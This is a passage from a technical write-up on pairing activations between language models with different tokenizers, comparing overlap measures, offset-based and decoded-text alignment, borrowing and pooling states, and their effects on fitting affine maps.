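Both methods were tested by giving Pythia models, which have about 50,000 tokens, Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. Each new token starts with its partner's vector, and then the model trains briefly. TokAlign kept 97.6% of the original benchmark performance after 5,000 training steps, and TokAlign++ kept 98.2% after 1,000. Before any training, though, TokAlign++ left the models with an average perplexity of 76 over 15 languages, against 5.5 to 7.0 for the unmodified ones. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token.)

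TokAlign++ also has a variant that skips GloVe and feeds each token's string to the model itself. Taking the last-layer state at the end of the string gave a starting loss of 6.0, versus 8.3 for averaging over all its pieces. This modestly supports representing a split word by its last token.

The quality of the matches varies. Gemma's Chinese token for "frequency" is paired with "Hz", and a Thai token for "they" with "they", but " mingled" is paired with "ograft" and a Thai token for "car" with " retrograde". Li and colleagues note that rare tokens have the worst matches because the corpus contains too few examples of them.

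A lexicon like this is of limited use for pairing activations because it matches entries in two vocabularies, not positions in a text. Where Gemma's input has the Chinese word for "frequency", Pythia's has the bytes of the same characters, with no "Hz" nearby to pair with Gemma's token.

### Two measures of overlap

The usual measure of how much two vocabularies share is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either:

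$$J = \frac{|V_s \cap V_t|}{|V_s \cup V_t|}$$

The Jaccard index is easy to confuse with the shared fraction of one vocabulary. Goddard and Fernandes Neto give the overlap of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 as 86%, which is 110,000 of Llama's 128,000 tokens. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, give a Jaccard index of 0.643 for the same pair. These figures are consistent, since Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000 tokens and 110 / (152 + 128 − 110) is about 0.65. The index is also lower when the vocabularies differ in size. By Liu and colleagues' count, Qwen3.5 contains 87% of Qwen3's vocabulary, but it is so much larger that the index is only 0.49. Qwen3 and GLM-Z1, which is from another Chinese developer, have an index of 0.68.

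A more serious weakness is that the Jaccard index gives the same weight to a token that occurs once in a billion words as to " the". *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), which measures overlap between languages, therefore weights tokens by how often they occur and leaves out tokens that contain only punctuation or spaces.

The exact match rate avoids the problem by using real text. Gorbett and Jana define it as the fraction of tokens that agree at corresponding positions when both tokenizers process the same text. "Corresponding" should mean equal offsets. In "The unbelievable result.", three of Qwen3's four tokens match by offset, but only "The" matches by index. Gorbett and Jana found that both measures correlate with how well one model's output layer can use another's states. Some of their values are:

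| Pair | Jaccard index | Exact match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 | 0.643 | 0.925 |
| Mistral NeMo and Llama 3 | 0.382 | 0.637 |
| Mistral NeMo and Qwen2.5 | 0.316 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | 0.063 | 0.227 |
| Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 | 0.061 | 0.151 |

The match rate is always the higher of the two, as expected if tokenizers mostly agree on common tokens. But the values for Gemma and Mistral 7B look too low. Both mark a leading space with "▁", while their partners use "Ġ". If the comparison used the stored entries without converting these markers, only tokens without a leading space could match, such as punctuation and word endings, which would give rates of about this size. TokAlign's 6% overlap figure for Pythia and Gemma almost certainly has this flaw, because TokAlign++ lists Gemma's "▁legend" as a new token and then pairs it with "Ġlegend".

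Vocabularies often overlap heavily because one was built on another. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers and finds that Llama 3's and OLMo 2's resemble GPT-4's because their makers built on its vocabulary. Qwen's makers did the same. Overlap also depends on the training algorithm. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares five English vocabularies of 128,000 tokens and finds that those built by merging, as in BPE, share far more tokens with each other than with those built from the top down.

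### What the discarded positions have in common

The main objection to anchors is that the positions they keep are not a random sample, so the map is fitted on one kind of position and applied to others.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists a sample of the tokens that Llama 2 shares with four other models. Most are short English words, fragments and programming terms, such as "river", "ound" and "Java". Pairing only shared tokens underrepresents rare words and names, because tokenizers split them, often in different places.

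Between Llama 3 and Qwen3, a number contains an anchor only if it has one, four, seven (and so on) digits, since only then is Llama's last group a single digit. In 1989 the only anchor is the final "9", so three of Qwen3's four tokens drop out. That anchor is also a poor one, because only Llama's activation contains the hint that the number is over. This removes many tokens from mathematical text, which is full of digits. The ends of paragraphs can also drop out, for example between Qwen3, which has a single token for a full stop followed by two newlines, and Qwen3.5, which uses two tokens for the same bytes.

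For other languages and for code, average token lengths put a ceiling on the share of anchors. If two tokenizers average $c_1$ and $c_2$ bytes per token on a text, with $c_1 < c_2$, the first produces more tokens, and there can be no more anchors than the second has tokens. So at most a fraction

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

of the first model's positions can be anchors. Li and colleagues' measurements of bytes per token in TokAlign++ give these ceilings:

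| Text | Llama 3 and Qwen2 | Llama 3 and Gemma | Pythia and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| German | 99% | 81% | 70% |
| Russian | 92% | 86% | 53% |
| Chinese | 81% | 87% | 53% |
| Python code | 98% | 81% | 97% |

The real shares must be lower, since two tokenizers can produce equally many tokens and still cut in different places.

The effect of this selection depends on how the two models are related. Suppose the target activation is an affine function of the source activation plus noise, with the same $W$ and $b$ everywhere, and the noise averages zero for any given source activation. Then choosing positions by their source activations makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the relation is curved, or differs between whole words and the ends of split ones, least squares finds the best map for anchors, which may fit poorly elsewhere. With ridge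 regression, if some direction in the source activations varies mainly inside numbers, it will hardly vary among the anchors, and the penalty will shrink the map to almost nothing along it. Measuring variance explained on held-out anchors would not reveal these problems, because the held-out pairs went through the same filter.

Using only shared tokens discards very little English text for many pairs of modern tokenizers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have an exact match rate of 0.925, so they lose about one position in thirteen, which is probably acceptable for a map for ordinary English prose. The case for this method is much weaker for mathematics, or for Russian text between Pythia and Gemma, where nearly half or more of Pythia's positions must be discarded.

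Some of the discarded positions could be kept. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method starts by using the same one-to-one match as its anchor rule, but it would also keep the pair " unbelievable" and "able".

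## Matching on shared character or byte boundaries

To apply the prefix criterion, we find the offsets where a token ends under both tokenizers. This keeps all the anchors and adds pairs like " unbelievable" and "able".

### Scanning the end offsets

Write $e_1 < \dots < e_n$ for the end offsets of the source's tokens and $f_1 < \dots < f_m$ for the target's. A two-pointer scan goes through both lists once:

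1. Start at the first token of each model, $i = 1$ and $j = 1$.
2. If $e_i = f_j$, pair position $i$ with position $j$ and move both pointers on by one.
3. If $e_i < f_j$, move only $i$ on. If $e_i > f_j$, move only $j$ on.
4. Stop when either list runs out.

With Qwen3 as the source and Ministral-3 as the target, "The unbelievable result." takes six comparisons and gives four pairs:

| Qwen3 token and its end | Ministral-3 token and its end | Result |
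|---|---|---|
| "The", 3 | "The", 3 | pair |
| " unbelievable", 16 | " unbel", 9 | move on in Ministral-3 |
| " unbelievable", 16 | "iev", 12 | move on in Ministral-3 |
| " unbelievable", 16 | "able", 16 | pair |
| " result", 23 | " result", 23 | pair |
| ".", 24 | ".", 24 | pair |

The scan makes at most $n + m$ comparisons and finds every shared boundary. Whichever pointer reaches a shared offset first stays there until the other reaches it, because the scan advances the pointer at the smaller offset.

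The scan uses the ends of tokens because tokens that begin at the same offset can end at different ones. For example, " unbelievable" in Qwen3 and " unbel" in Ministral-3 begin at the same offset, but by the end of its token Qwen3 has read seven more characters than Ministral-3. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), which compares information measures across models with different tokenizers, collects the byte offsets at which tokens of both models begin. These are nearly the same offsets as the shared ends, since each token begins where the previous one ended, so the tokens to pair are those that end at these offsets.

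Matching whole words can give fewer matches than scanning for shared boundaries. If one tokenizer splits " formula" into " for", "m" and "ula" and the other splits it into " form" and "ula", matching whole words gives one match. The scan gives two, because the tokenizers also share the boundary after " form". Words are also hard to define consistently across tokenizers, which differ in how they normalize and pre-split text. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), a method for giving a model a new tokenizer, rejects word matching for this reason.

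The number of pairs this adds to the anchors depends on the tokenizers. *CSD* (2026), a method for training a small model on the predictions of a larger one with a different tokenizer, uses essentially the same scan and counts the windows between shared boundaries by shape. The table gives the percentage of windows with each shape, where "A" is the first model named and "B" the second.

| Models A and B | One token each | Several in A, one in B | One in A, several in B | Several in both |
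|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 | 98.17 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 | 97.05 | 0.62 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | 90.55 | 3.00 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 | 89.75 | 2.49 | 6.32 | 1.44 |

A window with one token on each side is an anchor, so the other columns show the windows that the boundary rule adds. For Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the rule adds fewer than two windows in a hundred, and in most of those Qwen3 has several tokens where Llama has one. Numbers produce this pattern. In "1989", for example, the scan also pairs Llama's "198" with Qwen3's "8". With Gemma 3, the rule adds about ten windows in a hundred, which is enough to matter for a map that has to work on all positions.

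### Growing windows of decoded text

Jiralerspong and Bricken don't use offsets. Their procedure compares the text that the tokens decode to:

1. In each list, skip special tokens and tokens that consist only of whitespace.
2. Decode the current token of each model. If the two texts agree after normalization, pair the tokens and move on in both lists.
3. If they differ, treat each token as a window of length one and add the next token to the window whose text is shorter. Repeat until the texts agree.
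4. Keep the activation at the last token of each window (rather than, say, averaging over the window) and continue after both windows.
5. If the windows can't grow any further and the texts still differ, stop and return the pairs found so far.

In the example sentence, "The" matches immediately. The tokens " unbelievable" and " unbel" don't match, so the procedure extends the Ministral-3 window to " unbeliev" and then to " unbelievable", where the texts agree. It keeps the activations at " unbelievable" and "able". The tokens " result" and "." then match directly, giving the same four pairs as before.

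If both windows start at the same offset, the shorter text is always the beginning of the longer one, so the texts are equal exactly when the windows end at the same offset. Growing the shorter window is therefore the same as advancing the pointer with the smaller offset. The two methods can differ only when normalization makes different texts equal, when the skipped tokens matter, or when a token doesn't decode to its own text.

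The last of these happens when a tokenizer splits a character. Suppose the first model splits an emoji into two tokens and the second keeps it whole. The first fragment decodes to the replacement character, which Unicode uses for bytes that don't form a character. Both windows now decode to one character, but the characters differ. When the lengths are tied, Jiralerspong and Bricken's pseudocode extends the second model's window, which then contains the emoji and the token after it. The first model's window must then be extended to match, so the procedure misses the shared boundary right after the emoji. If the emoji ends the text, the second window has no token to add, and the procedure fails.

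Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the procedure on 1,000 texts drawn from their training data, which mixes web pages and chatbot conversations in equal parts:

| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts aligned to the end | 992 | 991 |
| Failures | 8 | 9 |
| of which chat texts | 7 | 7 |
| of which with special characters | 6 | 8 |
| of which with emoji | 1 | 4 |

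If the sample had the same half-and-half mix as the training data, about 1.4% of the chat texts failed to align, compared with only 0.2 to 0.4% of the web pages. Some of the emoji failures may be of the kind just described. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that so few failures do no harm, because similar content occurs in the texts that do align and they have 100 million pairs to train on. That seems right for the amount of data, but the losses aren't random. The procedure drops the rest of a text after a failure, so a long conversation with an emoji in the second message may contribute only its opening.

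The offset scan doesn't have this problem because offsets give absolute positions in the text. Where the tokenizers disagree, the scan moves on to the next shared boundary, however far away it is. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* points out that a valid segmentation always exists, since in the worst case the whole text is one segment.

### Four models at once

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train one sparse autoencoder to serve four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Training requires groups of four matching activations, one from each model. To find them, they extend Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure from two models to any number by repeatedly adding a token to the window with the shortest text until all the windows contain the same text.

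For 1989, Llama's first token is "198", while Qwen3 and Gemma start with "1". The procedure extends the Qwen3 and Gemma windows in turn until each contains "198". If the fourth model also ends a token after "198", the window closes and the final "9" matches in every model. A window can close only where all the tokenizers have a boundary, so adding a model cannot increase the number of usable positions in a given text and may reduce it.

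They also change three details. Before comparing texts, they apply NFKC (a Unicode normalization that replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones), ignore case, and collapse whitespace. They skip special tokens and whitespace-only tokens at the start of each window, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, but in all four lists. They limit each window to 16 tokens per model, and if a window reaches the limit, they drop the rest of that chunk of text and continue with the next.

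On 11,505 chunks of educational English web pages, this gave 4.0 million windows, and 93.0% of them closed on a single token in every model. The other figures differ little between models:

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per window | 1.075 | 1.048 | 1.060 | 1.054 |
| Kept positions as a share of all tokens | 91.2% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

Most of the missing 7 to 9% are tokens inside longer windows, where only the last token counts. Special and whitespace-only tokens make up another 1.9 to 3.4% of all tokens, and the dropped ends of chunks make up 0.05%.

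Only nine chunks failed, all because a window reached the 16-token limit. Seven of these windows were in scripts whose characters some of the tokenizers split: five Khmer phrases, one Hebrew word with vowel points and one Lao name. At two or three tokens per character, 16 tokens cover only five to eight characters, so even a short phrase can reach the limit. The other two were 17-digit strings in the identifiers of scientific papers. Ognev and colleagues explain that Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit, so 17 digits exceed the limit. This explanation is incomplete, because tokenizers with one token per digit have a boundary after every digit. The window would have closed within the first few digits if Llama's and OLMo's digit groups had ended at the same place. Qwen3 and Gemma alone would have matched on every digit, so the failure depends on comparing all four models.

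None of the nine would have stopped an offset scan. The limit makes sense for a procedure that can lose alignment, because without it a single mismatch could extend the windows to the end of the text. But it also rejects valid windows that are long.

These rates are for English prose. Ognev and colleagues skipped 1.9 to 3.4% of tokens, but the share would be higher for indented code, and failures like the nine rare ones would be normal on a Khmer corpus.

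Ognev and colleagues use character offsets to add a fifth model later. They store the offset where each window ends, tokenize the same text with the new model, and look for tokens that end at the stored offsets. If no token ends at an offset, they leave that position out of the new model's training only. The activations of the first four models therefore don't have to change.

### A completed alignment can still contain wrong pairs

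The 99% success rates are the share of texts for which the procedure reached the end. A text can count as a success even if the two activations in some pairs were computed from different text, and normalization is the main reason this can happen.

Both windows start at the same place, so if one text is longer, normalization has to remove the extra part before the two can match. Collapsing whitespace deletes characters, but ignoring case and applying NFKC do not.

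Suppose two newlines follow "The unbelievable result." and then a new paragraph begins. Qwen3 has a single token for the full stop and both newlines, which ends at character 26. GPT-2 has three tokens, ending at 24, 25 and 26. The result depends on how the procedure compares texts:

| Comparison | GPT-2 token paired with Qwen3's merged token | Newlines that GPT-2 has not yet read |
|---|---|---|
| End offsets | second newline | none |
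| Decoded text, unchanged | second newline | none |
| Decoded text, each run of whitespace collapsed to one space | first newline | one |
| Decoded text, whitespace collapsed and trimmed at the ends | "." | both |

In the third row, Qwen3's token becomes a full stop and a space, as do GPT-2's full stop and first newline together, so the window closes there. In the fourth row, both tokens become a bare full stop and match immediately. In both cases, the procedure skips the remaining newlines as whitespace-only tokens and continues from the first word of the new paragraph in both models. The error affects one pair, and the text still counts as a success.

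The normalization in SharedSAE can therefore pair states computed from different text, whether or not the collapsing step also trims the ends. Jiralerspong and Bricken's pseudocode also normalizes the texts but doesn't define how, so their pairs may contain the same errors.

The damage from such a pair depends on the text. In prose, a source model that has processed the text only up to the full stop can't determine whether the paragraph has ended. In Python code, a newline almost always follows the colon at the end of a function's first line, so a source model that has processed only up to the colon can predict the newline. The positions still don't match, because one model is about to produce the newline and the other the indented line after it.

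Mismatched tokens can be common in code. *CSD* lists the tokens without a one-to-one partner between Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in 500 short Python programs. One of these, a single token containing a closing bracket, a colon and a newline, occurred 431 times, in 314 of the programs. If Gemma ends a token after the colon, a comparison that trims whitespace will produce a wrong pair each time.

Errors are probably rare on English prose. Each one leaves at least one whitespace-only token for the procedure to skip, and whitespace-only and special tokens together made up at most 3.4% of any model's tokens in SharedSAE. That limits the errors to a few pairs in a hundred. There is some indirect evidence that they occur. Ognev and colleagues report that 93.0% of windows were single-token across four models, compared with 90.55% in CSD for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 alone, although adding models can only lower the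 share on the same text. Different texts may explain most of the gap, but a looser comparison also raises the share, because it counts Qwen3's token for a full stop with newlines as a one-token match for Gemma's full stop.

*CSD* avoids the problem by checking offsets before text. It first requires both token ranges to begin and end at the same offsets. It then decodes each range and checks that the texts are equal, are equal after removing whitespace at the ends, or are both only whitespace. The whitespace rules loosen the text check, but they can't change which tokens are in the range. In the example, Qwen3's merged token can match only the three GPT-2 tokens together.

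### Characters or bytes

An offset scan depends on accurate offsets. Most tokenizer software reports offsets in characters, which works as long as every token contains whole characters.

If a tokenizer splits a character, all the fragments end at the same character offset, so the scan can pair a whole character with its first fragment, as in the earlier Devanagari example. Byte offsets prevent this because each fragment ends at a different byte.

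The documentation of NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.x_token.token_aligner*, part of a library for training language models, describes a repair that keeps character offsets. The library first works out which tokens make up one character and gives them all the same offsets. It then merges consecutive tokens with exactly the same start and end into a cluster and scans over the clusters. The first step is needed because some tokenizers give the fragments of one character nested offsets instead of equal ones, and the scan would otherwise pair the outer fragment and leave the inner one unpaired.

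When most tokens hold whole characters, clusters and byte offsets select nearly the same pairs. They differ when both tokenizers split the same character. For example, an Amharic letter takes three bytes, and if both tokenizers give each byte its own token, byte offsets produce three pairs where clusters produce one. All three pairs are valid, since both models have received the same bytes by each position. Almost half of Qwen3.8's tokens in Amharic are single bytes of longer characters, so byte offsets produce many more pairs than clusters do.

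Byte offsets are also simple to compute by adding up the tokens' lengths in bytes, but the sums are right only if the tokens spell out the original text exactly. Some tokenizers first apply NFC, a Unicode normalization that joins a letter and a separate accent into one character. An "é" typed as two characters takes three bytes and its joined form takes two, so one such letter shifts every later offset in that model's list by one byte. Most shared boundaries after it would disappear, and the few that remained would be coincidences. The best protection is to apply NFC to the text before either tokenizer receives it and to check that the token lengths add up to the length of the text.

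Offsets that the software supplies need checking too. In *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*, a post on Hugging Face, justshao tokenized "Sample input" with the Llama 3 tokenizer and got the offsets (0, 0) for "Sample" and (6, 6) for " input" instead of the correct (0, 6) and (6, 12). A scan that matches end offsets would then pair Llama's " input" with the other model's "Sample", which ends at 6. Every later token would be one behind in the same way, and the scan would finish without an error. Comparing decoded text avoids this problem, and *CSD*'s final check would reject the pair because "Sample" and " input" are different strings.

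The two approaches compensate for each other's weaknesses, and using both takes little extra work. A researcher can find the pairs by byte offset, then decode a sample of them and compare the text up to each position. The share of sampled pairs that disagree is an estimate of the mispairing rate from this source.

### Positions to leave out

Some positions share a boundary and still don't belong in the fit.

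Tokenizer software usually gives special tokens the offset (0, 0). Pairing them by role, such as one model's end-of-text token with the other's, makes sense in distillation, and both *CSD* and NVIDIA do it. It makes less sense when fitting an affine map between the models' activations. Nothing comes before a start marker, so a model's activation there is the same in every text, and pairing two start markers adds the same pair of vectors to the fit thousands of times.

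In conversations, each model family wraps the messages in its own markers and headings, so the same reply begins at different offsets in the two inputs. NVIDIA's aligner therefore matches each reply separately, counting offsets from its first character and leaving out the wrappers. The pairs inside a reply no longer have identical prefixes, because each model's input includes its own wrapper. The library has an option to leave out the first pair of each reply, which is probably a sensible precaution for activations, because the wrapper comes immediately before that pair.

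The other common exclusion is the first real token of a text, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found very long vectors there in Qwen. In a least-squares fit, a vector ten times as long as the rest counts a hundred times as much as each of them, so in a text of 350 positions the first one alone would supply about 22% of the sum of squares. The fit would depend heavily on a position where, as noted earlier, the two models' activations often aren't comparable.

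Whether this exclusion is necessary depends on the layer. Ognev and colleagues found no position with a magnitude above eight times the median in any of their four models. They took activations about 85% of the way up each model, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken took them from the middle. The thresholds also differ, so some vectors in SharedSAE could still have exceeded Jiralerspong and Bricken's limit of twice the median.

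Excluding pairs whose target activations exceed a length limit can also bias the map, even if the relation between the models is the same everywhere, because it removes the cases where the target is unusually large for a given source. Choosing pairs by their source activations does not cause this bias. Dropping the first few positions of every text also avoids it, and the remaining pairs stay matched because the same positions are removed from both models.

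## Positions without a shared boundary: borrowing a state or pooling a span

A researcher fitting a map can keep only the positions at shared boundaries, but some uses of a map don't allow this. When one model passes its stored keys and values to another so that the second can skip processing the text, the second model needs an entry at each of its own positions. If Qwen3 passes them to Ministral-3, those positions include " unbel" and "iev", where Qwen3 has no boundary.

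The share of positions without a shared boundary depends on the pair of models. According to the window counts in *CSD*, at least 6% of Gemma 3's tokens end where Qwen3 has no boundary, compared with about 0.2% of Llama 3.2's. Such a position can be given the state of one nearby source token (borrowing) or a combination of several tokens' states (pooling).

### Borrowing from an earlier or a later token

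Yun and colleagues go back. In HeteroFold, their method for passing keys and values between model families, target token $j$ takes the source state at the latest shared boundary that does not lie beyond its own end:

$$a(j) = \max\{\, i : e_i \le f_j \ \text{and} \ e_i \ \text{is a shared boundary} \,\}$$

Here $e_i$ and $f_j$ are again the end offsets of the source and target tokens. Target tokens before the first shared boundary take the first source state.

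Gorbett and Jana look ahead. They map one model's final states into another model's space, so that the second model's output layer can turn them into words. Each target token takes the first source token that ends at the same offset or later:

$$a(j) = \min\{\, i : e_i \ge f_j \,\}$$

The two rules agree at every shared boundary. With Qwen3 as the source and Ministral-3 as the target, they differ at two positions:

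| Ministral-3 token and its end | Qwen3 state when borrowing back | Qwen3 state when borrowing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| "The", 3 | "The", 3 | "The", 3 |
| " unbel", 9 | "The", 3 | " unbelievable", 16 |
| "iev", 12 | "The", 3 | " unbelievable", 16 |
| "able", 16 | " unbelievable", 16 | " unbelievable", 16 |
| " result", 23 | " result", 23 | " result", 23 |
| ".", 24 | ".", 24 | ".", 24 |

In the opposite direction, both rules give the same pairs because every Qwen3 token ends at a shared boundary. Both then leave Ministral-3's states at " unbel" and "iev" unused.

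Borrowing ahead has the smallest distance here by Yun and colleagues' measure, at 1.8 characters, against 2.5 for borrowing back and 4.5 for same-index pairing. But the measure uses absolute distances, so it ignores which model is ahead, and that matters more than a character or two. At " unbel", borrowing back leaves Qwen3 six characters behind Ministral-3, so a map from Qwen3's state would have to predict text that Qwen3 hasn't read. Borrowing ahead instead puts Qwen3 seven characters ahead of Ministral-3.

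Gorbett and Jana's paper gives two versions of the rule. The one above is from the main text. The appendix swaps the roles, pairing each source token with a target token that ends at the same offset or later. With Ministral-3 as the source, this pairs " unbel" and "iev" with Qwen3's state after " unbelievable", so the target state now covers more text than the source state. Anyone who reimplements the method should choose between the versions deliberately, because their errors go in opposite directions.

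*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a rule that runs the source's tokenizer on the text of a single target token, without using offsets, and keeps the longest piece. If Ministral-3 splits the word on its own as it does in the sentence, Qwen3's " unbelievable" is paired with " unbel", because "iev" and "able" are shorter. This is an unfortunate choice, since "able" is the only piece whose state can reflect the whole word. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) criticises the method because dropping the other pieces may lose important information.

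### What a borrowed pair teaches the map

With either borrowing rule, several target tokens share one source vector. Suppose the target activations $y_1, \dots, y_m$ all have the same partner $x$, and let $\bar y$ be their average. Their part of the least-squares sum then splits in two:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert Wx + b - y_k \rVert^2 = m \, \lVert Wx + b - \bar y \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert y_k - \bar y \rVert^2$$

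The last term contains neither $W$ nor $b$, so no choice of map can reduce it. The remaining problem is the same as if $x$ had a single partner, $\bar y$, counted $m$ times.

Borrowing back therefore fits Qwen3's state after "The" to the average of Ministral-3's states after "The", " unbel" and "iev". Only the first is the right match, so filling the gaps with the other two worsens the fit for a pair that was already correct. Over many texts, the map learns to turn Qwen3's state after "The" into a blend of Ministral-3's state at that point and its typical state partway through whatever long word comes next.

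Borrowing ahead fits Qwen3's state after " unbelievable" to the average of Ministral-3's states after " unbel", "iev" and "able". Qwen3's state covers all the necessary text, and a flexible function could perhaps reconstruct each of the three states from it. An affine map has no input that indicates which state to produce, so it returns the same vector for all three.

The conflict is worst in the last layers, which Gorbett and Jana use, because a state there mostly encodes a prediction of the next token. After " unbelievable", Qwen3's state encodes a prediction of the next word, perhaps " result". After " unbel", Ministral-3's state probably encodes "iev". So the borrowed pair trains the map to turn a prediction of the next word into a prediction of the rest of the current word, which is already in the text.

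Borrowing a later state can also distort a common test of a map, the stitched model's next-token loss, which Chen and colleagues used. If the stitched model must predict what follows " unbel" from a source state that already covers "unbelievable", its input contains the answer, and the loss can make the map look better than it is. Such positions need to be left out of the test even if they are used to fit the map.

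Instead of using a fixed partner, *Swarm Telepathy* lets each target token attend, with learned weights, to the source tokens that end no later than it does. The target therefore never receives information from later text, and it can combine several earlier states, where Yun and colleagues copy one. But the method can't supply the part of the target token's text that those source tokens don't cover. For example, the only token in the sentence that Ministral-3's " unbel" can attend to is Qwen3's "The". The learned attention is also an additional model that needs training, so the closed-form fit of an affine map no longer applies.

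### Whether the fit matches the use

Borrowed pairs belong in the fit if the map will also be applied to borrowed states, as it will when passing on keys and values. The target has to fill its entries at " unbel" and "iev", and a fit that includes those positions minimises the average error over all the entries. But the entry at "able" comes from a source state that covers the whole word, so later tokens can get the word from that entry. A researcher might therefore reasonably prefer to fit on shared boundaries only, and borrow only when filling the entries, to keep the entries with matching text as accurate as possible.

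When generating text, Gorbett and Jana's setup maps the source's latest state at each step and uses the target's output layer to choose the next token. The source has then processed the text up to its current end, which is also where the target would be, so the source is never ahead. The pairs from borrowing ahead therefore train the map for a case that doesn't arise in generation. Dropping them would do little harm, because Gorbett and Jana had about 1.55 million token pairs for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 from only 4,000 questions, and the two tokenizers agree on most English text.

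During generation, the text can also end at a boundary that the two models wouldn't share in the finished text. If Ministral-3 generates " unbel" after "The", Qwen3's tokenizer has to split "The unbel" without the rest of the word. Qwen3 then has an activation at character 9, which it wouldn't have if it received the whole sentence at once. Both models have processed the same text, but Qwen3 rarely encounters this split in ordinary text, and the tests on artificially split words suggest that its state may be unusual.

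To include such endings in the fit, one can cut the texts before tokenizing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did something close to this when they fitted affine maps between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut at a word boundary halfway through. From each text they kept only the activation at the last token, which falls on the same word in every model, so each activation has a counterpart in the other models. Cutting at the ends of the target's tokens, rather than between words, would also produce texts that end in " unbel".

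With this approach, each text gives only one pair, whereas running text gives hundreds. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 pairs, only about three for each of the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama or Qwen activation. Half of the pairs come from the ends of complete sentences, a narrow selection of positions. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 13 to 47% on the questions and reviews they were intended for. The change in subject matter probably caused part of that drop, and the narrow selection of positions may have contributed.

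### Ways to pool a span

Pooling starts from a window between two shared boundaries. Suppose one model has $m$ tokens there, with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$. The common choices are:

| Pooling | Vector for the window |
|---|---|
| First | $h_1$ |
| Last | $h_m$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k h_k$ |
| Maximum | the largest value in each coordinate, taken over all $m$ activations |
| Learned weights | $\sum_k \alpha_k h_k$, with $\alpha_k = e^{q \cdot h_k} / \sum_l e^{q \cdot h_l}$ |

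In the last row, $q$ is a learned vector, and the weights $\alpha_k$ are positive and add up to 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains $q$ together with a classifier, so that the tokens most useful for classification get the most weight.

Pooling has many variants. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) also tests weighting each piece of a word by its rarity, because a plain average gives an informative piece and a common ending the same weight. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 methods for pooling whole texts, including one that averages only each word's final token and one that weights tokens by how much attention they receive.

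For an affine map, the mean has a convenient property. Mapping an average gives the same result as averaging the mapped vectors:

$$W \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_k h_k \Big) + b = \frac{1}{m} \sum_k (W h_k + b)$$

The same holds for any fixed weights that add up to 1. It fails for the maximum, because rotating the activation space changes which values are largest, even though it doesn't change what an affine map can do. The coordinates of two models' residual streams have no shared meaning, so taking the maximum before fitting a map makes little sense. Learned weights have a different drawback, because $q$ and $W$ must be trained together and the closed-form solution is lost.

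### Averaging between shared byte boundaries

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use mean pooling to find neurons that behave alike in different models. A neuron here is one coordinate of the intermediate vector in a layer's feed-forward part. They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, in four steps:

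1. Run both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and record for each token the bytes it covers.
2. Keep only the byte boundaries that both tokenizers share. These divide the text into spans, and no token crosses from one span into another.
3. In each span, average each neuron's values over the model's tokens, which leaves one value per neuron and span.
4. Compute the correlation over all spans between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match.

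For Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the example sentence would have four spans. Pooling would average each Ministral-3 neuron's values at " unbel", "iev" and "able" into one, and leave each Qwen3 neuron's value at " unbelievable" unchanged.

As a control, Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's positions before computing the correlations. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, and their number no longer grew systematically with model size, so the matches depend on the pairing as a whole. The control can't show whether the mean was the best way to pool, because shuffling breaks every pair, including the many in which each model has one token.

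The mean is a sensible choice for this purpose because a neuron may respond to only one piece of a word, and the last token would often miss that response. If Ministral-3 splits " unbelievable" into three tokens and a neuron has the value 3 at " unbel" and 0 at the other two, the mean is 1 and the last value is 0. But a matching Qwen3 neuron might have the value 3 at the single token " unbelievable", so the mean understates the response by a factor that depends on how many tokens the word has. The maximum would be 3 in both models. Taking the maximum makes sense here, unlike in the residual stream, because the method compares the values of individual neurons.

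### Why an average mixes different prefixes

For maps between residual streams, the mean has a more basic problem. Consider the best possible case, in which one affine relation holds exactly whenever both models have read the same text. Write $x(p)$ and $y(p)$ for the source and target activations after the text $p$, so that $y(p) = W x(p) + b$ for every $p$. Suppose the target has $m$ tokens in a window, ending after the texts $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and the source has one token, ending after $p_m$. The target's average is then

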